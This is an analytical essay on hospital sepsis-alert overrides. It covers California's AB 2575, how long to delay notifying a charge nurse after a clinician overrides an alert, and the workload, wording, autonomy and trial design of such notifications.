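The word "solely" could matter a lot after a delayed notice. Suppose the hospital disciplined Mrs. Ames's nurse for overriding the alert and for not repeating the vital signs within half an hour. Under AB 2575, the hospital could argue that the missed check was a separate reason for the discipline and cite the 14:34 message as evidence. Complaints to the Labor Department under S. 2997 would follow the burden of proof in an aviation whistleblower law. The nurse would have to show that the override contributed to the punishment, and the hospital would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the same punishment without the override.

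The sponsors had narrowed AB 2575 considerably by then. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's April analysis, *AB 2575* (2026), describes a version that also prohibited employers from using technology to replace workers' professional judgment and required detailed disclosures about each AI tool. The committee's amendments removed the prohibition and added the word "solely". Legislators had also dropped the disclosure rules by the final version, according to the successive versions of the bill on CalMatters' site.

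Hospitals remained opposed to the bill. In a letter of August 18, the California Hospital Association argued that a hospital could face liability for correcting a clinician's mistake through peer review or discipline, which would leave it unable to deal with overrides that harmed patients. An association spokesman had made a similar argument to Capitol Weekly, where Ortega maintained that nurses "must still follow the standard of care." Legislators amended the bill three more times after the letter, and the final text lets an employer offer evidence that it acted for another reason, such as the clinician's failure to meet that standard. The association's *AB 2575*, a later summary, still objects that a hospital could not have taken adverse action "even when a patient is harmed". That is correct if the override was the only reason for the action, but evidence of careless practice would have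 given the hospital a defense.

According to Bihorac's summary of the veto message, Newsom objected that the Labor Commissioner would have to decide questions about clinical standards beyond the office's expertise. The sponsors had tried to prevent this. Under the final text, the commissioner would decide whether the employer had retaliated and would not have to rule on whether the worker had met the standard of care.

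In practice, the two questions are hard to separate. If a hospital says it suspended a nurse for a dangerous delay and the nurse says it was for ignoring the AI, the commissioner has to decide whether the hospital's reason is the real one. They could check without medical training whether the hospital had suspended other nurses for similar delays. But they would also want to know how serious the delay was, and might need a clinical expert to judge that. The objection has some force, but it seems like a reason to give the commissioner access to clinical advice rather than to leave nurses without the protection.

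An earlier bill went further to avoid the problem. LegiScan's *AB 858* (2022) shows that California's legislature passed a measure in 2022 that required the patient's physician to approve any override of hospital technology or clinical guidelines. It protected workers who asked to override or discussed doing so, and it prohibited the Labor Commissioner from ruling on claims about actual overrides. The governor vetoed that bill too. Its approval rule would have suited Hart's dispute, which a physician resolved, but it would have been impractical for alerts like Mrs. Ames's. Needing a physician's approval to dismiss each false alarm would give a nurse little more freedom than needing a supervisor's.

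Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports that Newsom signed seven of the nine AI bills unions had pushed for. The president of the California Labor Federation welcomed the result but said there was still work to do on AI in health care. A California nurse whose employer punishes her for an override can still rely on existing employment and professional law, but not on the specific protection that AB 2575 would have added.

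### Blame for following an alert

AB 2575 also dealt with the opposite mistake, in which a clinician follows bad advice. Suppose Hart had given the fluids and the woman's lungs had filled. If she sued the company that made the software, the company might argue that a competent nurse would have seen the catheter and refused. It could call his failure to override the alert a "superseding cause", a later event that breaks the link between the company's conduct and the harm. If a court agreed, the company would owe nothing.

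The bill would have prohibited developers and hospitals from using that defense. They could still have argued that the nurse shared the blame, that they couldn't have foreseen the harm, or that they had taken reasonable precautions such as warning about the software's limits. A jury might have found the nurse 30% at fault, but the company couldn't have escaped liability just because he didn't override. The ban would not have applied to malpractice suits against individual licensed clinicians. California already prohibits defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, so the two rules would have made it harder to put all the blame on either the machine or the person using it.

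National Nurses United describes the provision as a way to stop companies from scapegoating health care workers. There is some evidence that companies can't count on clinicians to catch their software's errors. A committee analysis on CalMatters' site cites a 2023 experiment in which clinicians diagnosed lung and heart conditions from X-rays. They were right 73% of the time without AI, 76% to 78% with a well-designed model, and only 62% with a deliberately biased one. However, the hospital coalition warned that the bill's liability provisions would force providers to consider whether to keep using beneficial tools. Patients would be harmed if providers turned off a sepsis alert that was helping them.

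According to Bihorac, the veto message doesn't mention this provision, so Newsom's view of it is unknown. Legislators could bring it back as a separate bill, without the retaliation rules he objected to.

A delayed notice would add another person to any such lawsuit. If the charge nurse got the message and did nothing, a developer could argue that two people had failed to correct the mistake. The record could also help the bedside nurse if they had typed a clinical reason for the override, such as "on dialysis, fluids may be dangerous" at 14:04. The message would then be evidence that the charge nurse had seen that reason before telling the nurse to give the fluids anyway.

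## Setting the delay, the message and the workload

Every hospital described so far had to decide who hears about an alert, how soon, and what makes the software stop. The table compares their choices with those on the invented ward where Mrs. Ames's nurse overrode an alert.

| System | First to get the alert | Who hears next | Timer | What stops it | Clinician's freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
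| TREWS | Whoever opens the patient list | Nobody | None | An answer | May dismiss, defer or ignore it |
| COMPOSER | Emergency nurse | The doctor, if the nurse chooses | None | Any answer, for 8 or 12 hours | May dismiss or ignore it |
| SCREEN | Bedside nurse, physician and charge nurse | Nobody else | None | The physician's yes or no | Nurse must call; physician may say no |
| West Middlesex | Bedside nurse | Nurse in charge | 30 minutes | Any acknowledgement | May answer "no action" |
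| C.S. Mott | Bedside nurse | Charge nurse | 15 minutes, repeating | A completed screen | May score the child as low risk |
| Atlanta | Bedside nurse | Charge nurse, at once | Reminders every 15 minutes | A huddle decision or a lower score | Nurse must call; doctor may end it |
| Duke | Response-team nurse | Emergency physician | None | The physician's review | Physician decides |
| Kaiser | Remote nurse | Response nurse, then physician | None | The physician's decision | Staff must check; physician decides |
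| WellSpan | Remote nurse | Patient's nurse or physician | The remote nurse's judgment | A response that satisfies the remote nurse | May disagree, but somebody keeps watching |
| Mrs. Ames's ward | Bedside nurse | Charge nurse | 30 minutes from the override | New vital signs | The override stands |

Only the invented ward starts a timer when a clinician overrides an alert, so a hospital that wants this design has to base its settings on other evidence.

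### How much harm half an hour does

Arabi and colleagues justified the SCREEN alert partly with *Delay Within the 3-Hour Surviving Sepsis Campaign Guideline on Mortality* (Pruinelli, Westra and colleagues, 2018). That study used the records of 5,072 patients from one health system in the American Midwest, 27.8% of whom died in the hospital. For each recommended step, the researchers matched patients who got it sooner with similar patients who got it later, and looked for the delay at which the difference in deaths became statistically significant. The delay was 20 minutes for a lactate test, 50 minutes for blood cultures, 100 minutes for fluids and 125 minutes for antibiotics.

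The 20-minute figure for lactate is shorter than a 30-minute timer, but it doesn't show that harm starts after 20 minutes or that shorter delays are safe. It comes from a retrospective study, and the point at which a difference becomes statistically significant depends partly on the number of patients. Pruinelli and colleagues concluded that there was no evidence that even three hours is safe.

More recent studies also link long delays to more deaths but are less clear about short ones. Hsieh, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal timing of antibiotics administration for sepsis or septic shock*, followed 15,317 emergency patients at one hospital in Taiwan. Of those who got antibiotics within an hour of triage, 35.9% died, compared with 47.4% of the rest. Most of that gap came from other differences between the groups, and after adjusting for these, the hazard of death was only 6.4% lower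 with early treatment. The risk rose more noticeably after three hours. The records span 1998 to 2022, and sepsis care changed a great deal in that time.

*Adverse effects of delayed antimicrobial treatment and surgical source control* analysed 4,792 intensive care patients in a German trial and found that 28-day mortality rose by 0.42 percentage points for each hour without antibiotics. At that rate, a half-hour delay would mean about one extra death for every 480 patients with sepsis, if the delay itself causes the deaths. When the researchers grouped patients by waiting time, they found no significant difference in mortality between treatment within an hour and treatment after one to three hours, or three to six. Beyond six hours, the odds of death were 41% higher.

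Half an hour can matter more for some patients than it does on average. Gross, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups*, used COMPOSER and a second model, which predicts shock, to sort 34,087 emergency patients at two California health systems who were not yet in shock. At the main site, short-term mortality, which included discharge to hospice, was 1.9% among patients with only possible sepsis and a low risk of shock, and 23.2% among those with probable sepsis and a high risk of shock. Patients in the low-risk group did about equally well whether they got antibiotics before or after one hour, and the same was true at three hours. Patients with probable sepsis died less often if they got antibiotics in the first hour.

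All this evidence comes from patients whom someone eventually suspected of having sepsis. Gross and colleagues included a patient only after staff had ordered at least two of antibiotics, blood cultures and a lactate test, and Hsieh and colleagues excluded anyone who waited 24 hours or more for antibiotics. A clinician who mistakenly overrides an alert may order none of these tests or treatments. The studies can therefore suggest how much harm a half-hour delay does, but not the harm of missing the patient altogether.

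The 30-minute timer is also only part of the wait. At West Middlesex, staff took more than two and a half hours on average to acknowledge an alert. A hospital that slow to respond would gain little by cutting its timer to 15 minutes, and would do better to find out why staff take so long.

### Seconds on a monitor, minutes on a ward

Engineers have studied delays longest in bedside monitors, where a pause of a few seconds removes many false alarms. Pierson's *Reducing Ineffective and False Alarms in the ICU* summarizes a study of a medical intensive care unit with about six alarms an hour in each room. Staff acted on 23% of them within five minutes. The researchers calculated that requiring a change to last 19 seconds before the alarm sounded would have removed 67% of the ineffective and ignored alarms.

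Results from general wards are similar. *Multi-parameter vital sign database to assist in alarm optimization* used 94,575 hours of monitoring to predict how many low-oxygen alarms different settings would produce. With the limit at 85%, lengthening the delay from 20 to 40 seconds cut the predicted number from 4.8 to 2.7 per patient per day. McGrath, Perreard and colleagues (2022) found that a 15-second delay removed 71% of the oxygen alarms that remained after they had lowered the limit to 80%.

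These delays work because the reading corrects itself. When a patient moves a finger, the oxygen reading dips, then returns to normal ten seconds later without anyone intervening. On Mrs. Ames's ward, staff take vital signs by hand, so no new reading will appear during the half hour unless someone takes one. The delay there has to give a person time to act, and the monitor studies can't show how long that person needs.

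A labor ward at the University of Michigan provides closer evidence. *Use of a novel electronic maternal surveillance system to generate automated alerts* (Klumpner, Kountanis and colleagues, 2018) describes software that reads the monitors every minute. If a woman's blood pressure or heart rate is far out of range, the software waits ten minutes to give the nurse time to notice, then pages the nurse to verify the reading. It pages the doctors if a second reading is abnormal or if half an hour passes without a check.

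In 91 days, the nurses got 1,180 of these pages and the obstetric staff got 947. Judging by the totals alone, the nurse's half hour spared the doctors only about one page in five. The share could be somewhat higher, because a few pages to doctors, such as those for severe anemia, were sent without waiting for the nurse. The load was still light, with a nurse covering two rooms getting a page about every two and a half days. Klumpner and colleagues had also raised the thresholds and turned off paging while women were pushing, which probably reduced the number of pages more than the delays did. They chose the delays by consensus and didn't test whether other delays, or none, would have been safer.

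### Shorter waits for sicker patients

A delay is worthwhile if the interruptions it saves are worth more than the harm it does. In symbols, a wait of *t* minutes is justified when

k × c(t) > p × h × t

Here *c(t)* is the share of messages that somebody cancels within *t* minutes, and *k* is the harm done by interrupting the charge nurse unnecessarily. On the other side, *p* is the chance that the patient has sepsis, and *h* is the harm each minute of waiting does to a patient who has it.

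Nobody has measured *k* or *h* well enough to calculate the best delay, but the formula shows which way to adjust the timer. The harm grows with every minute of delay, while cancellations level off because most nurses who mean to go back will have done so within about half an hour. If the patient is more likely to have sepsis, or is closer to shock, the harm of waiting exceeds the benefit sooner, so the delay should be shorter.

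Designers of monitor alarms already match the delay to the urgency. *Reduction of clinically irrelevant alarms in patient monitoring by adaptive time delays* (Schmid, Goepfert and colleagues, 2017) varies the delay with how far a reading has strayed and with the vital sign involved, since staff need to know about falling blood pressure sooner than about falling temperature. *Approaches to Clinical Alarm Management* (2017), from AAMI, a medical technology association, gives an example in which a low-oxygen alarm waits 30 seconds, but an alarm for a stopped heart goes immediately to both the nurse and the charge nurse. The sepsis guideline also allows less time in more urgent cases, with a limit for antibiotics of one hour in shock and three hours in possible sepsis without shock. If those limits ran from the alert, a 30-minute delay would use up half of the first but a sixth of the second.

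Mrs. Ames's ward could set its timer the same way. The cutoffs below are invented, and a hospital would need to test its own.

| When the clinician overrides | Wait before the charge nurse hears |
|---|---|
| Two qSOFA points and no obvious source of infection | 30 minutes |
| Two points and recent surgery or a known infection | 15 minutes |
| Three points, or systolic pressure below 90 | None, and the software also pages the rapid response team |

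Mrs. Ames had had bowel surgery two days earlier, so the charge nurse would have received the message at 14:19 instead of 14:34. That would have helped Mrs. Ames. But at 14:20 her nurse set off to repeat the readings, and if no patient had fallen in the next bay, the message would have been unnecessary.

### Counting the messages

The charge nurse's workload under delayed notice is simple to estimate:

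messages per day = alerts per day × share overridden × share not canceled

Suppose a ward has 12 alerts a day, clinicians override 70% of them, and somebody cancels 60% of those within 30 minutes. The charge nurse would receive 8.4 messages a day with immediate notice and about 3.4 with a 30-minute delay. If 5% of the delayed messages concern patients who have sepsis, the charge nurse would reach one such patient about every six days, half an hour later than with immediate notice.

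The other five overrides a day never reach the charge nurse, which adds a risk beyond that half hour. If 5% of those patients have sepsis too, then about every four days there is another patient with sepsis whose care depends on whether the person who repeated the vital signs acted on them. A good cancel condition would make that share much lower than 5%, but if any charted reading cancels the message, there is no reason to expect it to be lower.

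Changing the inputs changes the case for a delay.

| Ward | Alerts per day | Overridden | Canceled | Messages, immediate | Messages, delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 12 | 70% | 60% | 8.4 | 3.4 |
| Few nurses go back | 12 | 70% | 20% | 8.4 | 6.7 |
| Nearly all go back | 12 | 70% | 90% | 8.4 | 0.8 |
| Very noisy alert | 30 | 90% | 60% | 27 | 10.8 |
| About as quiet as SCREEN | 0.7 | 67% | 60% | 0.5 | 0.2 |

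The 20% in the second row is close to the rate implied by the Michigan labor ward's totals, though a recheck there stopped the page only if the reading had returned to normal. At that rate, a delay spares the charge nurse fewer than two messages a day. On a ward as quiet as those in SCREEN, immediate notice would mean only one message every two days, so a delay would hardly reduce the workload and would have to be justified by what it does for the clinician. On the very noisy ward, the charge nurse would still receive nearly 11 messages a day with the delay, so that hospital needs a better alert more than it needs a delay.

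The share of true cases matters as much. If one patient in eight had sepsis, as among patients whose alerts clinicians dismissed in TREWS, the charge nurse would reach a septic patient every two or three days, and the half-hour delay would do more harm.

The formula leaves out alerts that nobody answers, and it gives only an average. The example averages 1.7 messages per 12-hour shift, but if they arrive at random, about one shift in 11 will have four or more. They may well not arrive at random, because the busiest shifts are also when bedside nurses don't get back to their patients in time.

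### When there are more messages than visits

Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, analyze what happens when alerts lead people to ask for scarce help. In their simplest example, 100 people have levels of need spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the software ranks them perfectly. Each person asks for help with a probability of 0.1, or 0.6 if the software flags them. There are 20 places, which are assigned at random if more than 20 people ask.

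Flagging the top 10 people brings in about 15 requests, which leaves five places empty. Flagging the top 20 fills every place and meets a total need of 14.0. With the top 30, the total rises slightly to 14.2, because the extra flagged people crowd out some with less need who would have asked anyway. With the top 40, it falls back to 14.0, because people with less need now take places from people with more. Chan and colleagues call the empty places underutilization and the crowding out cannibalization. Their rule is to calculate how many flags would fill the places and how many would give the highest average need per place, then use the larger number.

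The differences in that example are small, but they get larger when few people need help. The researchers used records from eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals to simulate a sepsis program that the hospital system was considering. In the simulation, one physician assistant covered 200 patients in an eight-hour shift and had time to check between 10 and 100 of them. An alert raised a patient's chance of being checked from 0.1 to 0.6. With two ordinary thresholds, which flag the top 20% or 40% of patients, the assistant reached up to 40% fewer septic patients in time than with the best threshold. Making up for a 40% loss would take about 67% more staff time. When the assistant had the least time, the best threshold for Epic's model flagged only the top 8% of patients, or 16 people.

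They also compared Epic's model with one they had built, which was slightly less accurate across all thresholds. When the assistant could make only 10 to 30 checks, the less accurate model found 13.1% more septic patients on average, because it did better at the thresholds the assistant had time for. A hospital that buys the model with the best overall score may be paying for accuracy at thresholds it will never use.

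The simulation depends on the 0.1 and the 0.6, which are estimates from a clinician at the hospital, not measurements. It also counts how many patients the assistant checked rather than how many survived. But if a message to a charge nurse has a similar effect, four in ten patients still won't get a visit. In the 12-alert example, the messages would then lead to a visit to a septic patient once every ten days instead of every six.

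In the model, the filter can also be too strict. If a charge nurse has time for four visits a shift and gets 1.7 messages, the hospital could use the spare time by shortening the timer or letting fewer things cancel it. If the charge nurse has time for only one visit, the hospital would do better to send only the overrides with the worst readings than to leave the choice to chance.

### Asking for a second look

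The message at 14:34 could read: "Mrs. Ames, bed 12. At 14:00, breathing rate 24, blood pressure 98. Sepsis alert overridden at 14:04. Reason given: 'just walked, will repeat.' No repeat recorded. Please look in." Or it could read: "Mrs. Ames, bed 12. Sepsis alert not followed. Start sepsis protocol."

The shorter version leaves out everything the charge nurse would need to disagree with it. In the 12-alert example, 19 of every 20 messages concern patients who don't have sepsis, so an instruction to treat would be wrong 19 times out of 20. Some clinicians would follow it anyway, as some physicians followed poor advice in Sivaraman and colleagues' experiment. An instruction would also put the charge nurse on the software's side in any dispute, and Adam Hart says his charge nurse took that side.

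If the alert is wrong, asking for a second look does much less harm, because the charge nurse only spends a few minutes with a patient who is fine. But a second look is easier to put off, so the software should ask the nurse to record an outcome, such as "seen, no concern", "seen, doctor called" or "can't go".

Small differences in wording also matter. AAMI compares two ways of reporting the same racing heart, "HR > 200" and "HR = 224". Only the second gives the nurse the actual heart rate, and adding the breathing rate and oxygen level shows whether anything else is wrong.

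The charge nurse also needs the authority to act on a second look. Arabi and colleagues cite a before-and-after study of a program that trained staff to recognize sepsis and let nurses call the rapid response team directly. The median time from a qSOFA warning to that call fell from 11.8 hours to 1.7 hours. The training may explain much of the change, but a charge nurse who has to find a doctor before anyone will come can lose far more time than the half-hour delay before the notice.

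### A busy charge nurse, a doctor's override and new readings

AAMI advises hospitals to ask, before sending every unanswered alarm to the charge nurse, whether one person can handle them all and what happens when that person isn't available. If Mrs. Ames were one of the charge nurse's own patients, the charge nurse would be the one who overrode the alert, and the software would message that same nurse half an hour later.

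HealthTrust's *Escalation Protocol* sets fallbacks for technicians who watch heart monitors from a central station. If a patient's signal disappears, the technician tells the nurse, then the charge nurse after two minutes, then a supervisor after two more. One minute later, the technician calls a rapid response. Two minutes is enough to reattach a wire but not to finish with another patient, so a sepsis message needs longer. On Mrs. Ames's ward, the message could go to a rapid response nurse if the charge nurse hadn't opened it by 14:44. If the charge nurse answers "Can't go," it should go to that nurse immediately. In one of AAMI's examples, a nurse in an isolation gown declines an alarm, and the software passes it straight to the charge nurse.

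A physician's override makes it harder to choose a cancel condition. Suppose the surgical resident overrides the alert at 14:04 and a nursing assistant charts routine vital signs at 14:20. If any new reading cancels the message, the timer stops even though the resident hasn't seen it. The software could instead cancel the message only when the physician opens the new results, or only if they are normal. The hospital also needs a time limit for a more senior doctor to step in if the charge nurse checks on the patient and still disagrees with the resident. For its own standard on senior review, NICE suggests that hospitals agree on a timeframe locally.

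On Mrs. Ames's ward, new readings cancel the message even if they are worse. It would be safer to cancel it if the new readings no longer meet the alert's rule, and to send it early if they are worse. On the Michigan labor ward, new readings can either stop the message or speed it up.

That change gives nurses less discretion. Some patients always have a systolic pressure of 95, and under the stricter rule their nurses could repeat the reading, correctly judge it normal for that patient, and still trigger a message. Klumpner and colleagues' system lets clinicians change the limits for an individual patient and shows an icon on the unit's display when they do. The decision stays with the clinician, and colleagues can see it.

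### Does the delay protect autonomy?

The claim that delayed notice preserves autonomy depends on which kind of autonomy is meant.

If clinician autonomy means deciding without permission, the delay makes no difference, because autonomy depends on the charge nurse having no veto. Adding a timer does not protect it if the charge nurse can order the protocol.

Autonomy can also mean having time to reconsider before anyone else is involved, and the delay does help with that. In the 12-alert example, five overrides a day never reach the charge nurse. If clinicians went back after only 38% of overrides, the rate at which doctors in Samal and colleagues' study promised to repeat a measurement, the charge nurse would get 5.2 messages a day instead of 3.4. But even a nurse who is certain that the alert is wrong must go back and chart a new set of readings within half an hour, or the system will notify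 the charge nurse. Nurses at Kaiser's hospital in Modesto have a similar duty, and one of them objects to it.

The delay may slightly weaken clinicians' freedom to override alerts without penalty. An immediate message shows the charge nurse only that a colleague disagreed with the software, while a delayed one also shows that the colleague then did nothing that the software could detect. The delay reduces the number of messages, but each looks more like an accusation, and a manager who later reads through them will see a list of apparent lapses.

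To time the delay, the software has to record every override, including those the charge nurse never hears about. This strengthens the objection that delayed notice is surveillance.

Supporters can reply that hospitals already log these overrides, which is true but doesn't excuse new uses of the log. Their stronger argument is that a charge nurse is supposed to know which patients might be getting worse. This justifies telling the charge nurse about the patient, but not telling a manager about the nurse who overrode the alert. To limit the messages to that purpose, a hospital can delete them after a few weeks and exclude them from performance reviews. It would still have to keep what the law requires for the patient's record, and a lawyer could ask for that record after a death.

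Some clinicians may also want the message. A junior nurse who overrides an alert at 3 a.m. may find it easier to use her own judgment if she knows the charge nurse could catch a mistake. Nobody seems to have asked nurses whether they see it that way.

### What to measure

NICE defines its measure of senior review as a simple fraction: of the high-risk patients who haven't improved within an hour, how many did a senior doctor see? A hospital could start with a similar one. Of all the patients whose alerts clinicians overrode, how many did somebody reassess in person within 30 minutes? Other figures would show whether the pathway is working as intended:

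- how many patients turn out to have sepsis after an override, counted separately for canceled and delivered messages
- the time from override to antibiotics in those patients
- the share of messages that the charge nurse answers, how quickly, and what changes as a result
- antibiotics and fluids given to patients who turn out not to have sepsis
- how often clinicians override alerts before and after the pathway starts
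- how many cancellations come in the last few minutes before the timer runs out

If overrides drop sharply without the alert getting more accurate, clinicians may be accepting alerts to avoid the message. A cluster of cancellations at minute 28 would suggest hurried or invented checks. A hospital could test for this by comparing the charted figures with a monitor or an observer's readings. A ward with one delivered message about real sepsis every six days would have only about five a month, so hospitals should combine data from several wards before drawing conclusions.

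### A trial of immediate, delayed and no notice

Researchers could randomize wards to immediate notice of an override, notice after 30 minutes without a recheck, or no notice. Randomizing wards makes more sense than randomizing patients, because a charge nurse who gets messages about some patients may start to watch the others differently. All three groups should run during the same months to avoid SCREEN's problem with the pandemic.

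Every ward would work the same way apart from the notice, and an override would silence the alert for the same length of time on each. SCREEN's organizers revealed each group's assignment only a month before it started, which left time for training. The same timing would work here. As with SCREEN's masked alert, the software could silently log the messages it would have sent on wards with no notice, so that researchers could compare similar patients in all three groups. Patients with signs of shock would stay out of the experiment, and staff on every ward would alert the rapid response team about them immediately.

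Deaths would be a poor main outcome for a trial comparing immediate and delayed notice. If 20% of patients with sepsis die, half an hour would change that by about 0.2 percentage points at the rate in the German study. The trial would need more than half a million septic patients in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting that difference.

The comparison with no notice has a better chance of detecting a difference, because a charge nurse might find some patients hours earlier. To detect a fall in mortality from 20% to 17%, researchers would need about 2,600 septic patients per group, and more after allowing for similarities between patients on the same ward. With 12 alerts a day and sepsis in 5% of overrides, about 50 wards could supply enough patients in a year. At SCREEN's alert rate, it would take more than 900 wards.

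The time from an override to the next bedside assessment is a more practical main outcome, measured in every patient whose alert a clinician overrode, not only those diagnosed with sepsis. Observers would need to check a sample of the assessments, because the timer gives clinicians an incentive to chart an assessment even if they haven't done one. For safety, the researchers would track deaths and unplanned transfers to intensive care in all three groups. They would also decide in advance how much slower treatment could be before they would reject delayed notice.

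The same trial could test whether delayed notice protects clinicians' autonomy better than immediate notice does. Researchers would compare how often clinicians in each group override alerts, and ask them in anonymous surveys whether they had ever followed an alert they thought was wrong. If delayed notice is better, fewer clinicians should say yes in that group than in the immediate-notice group. Answers from the wards with no notice would show how much pressure comes from the alert alone.
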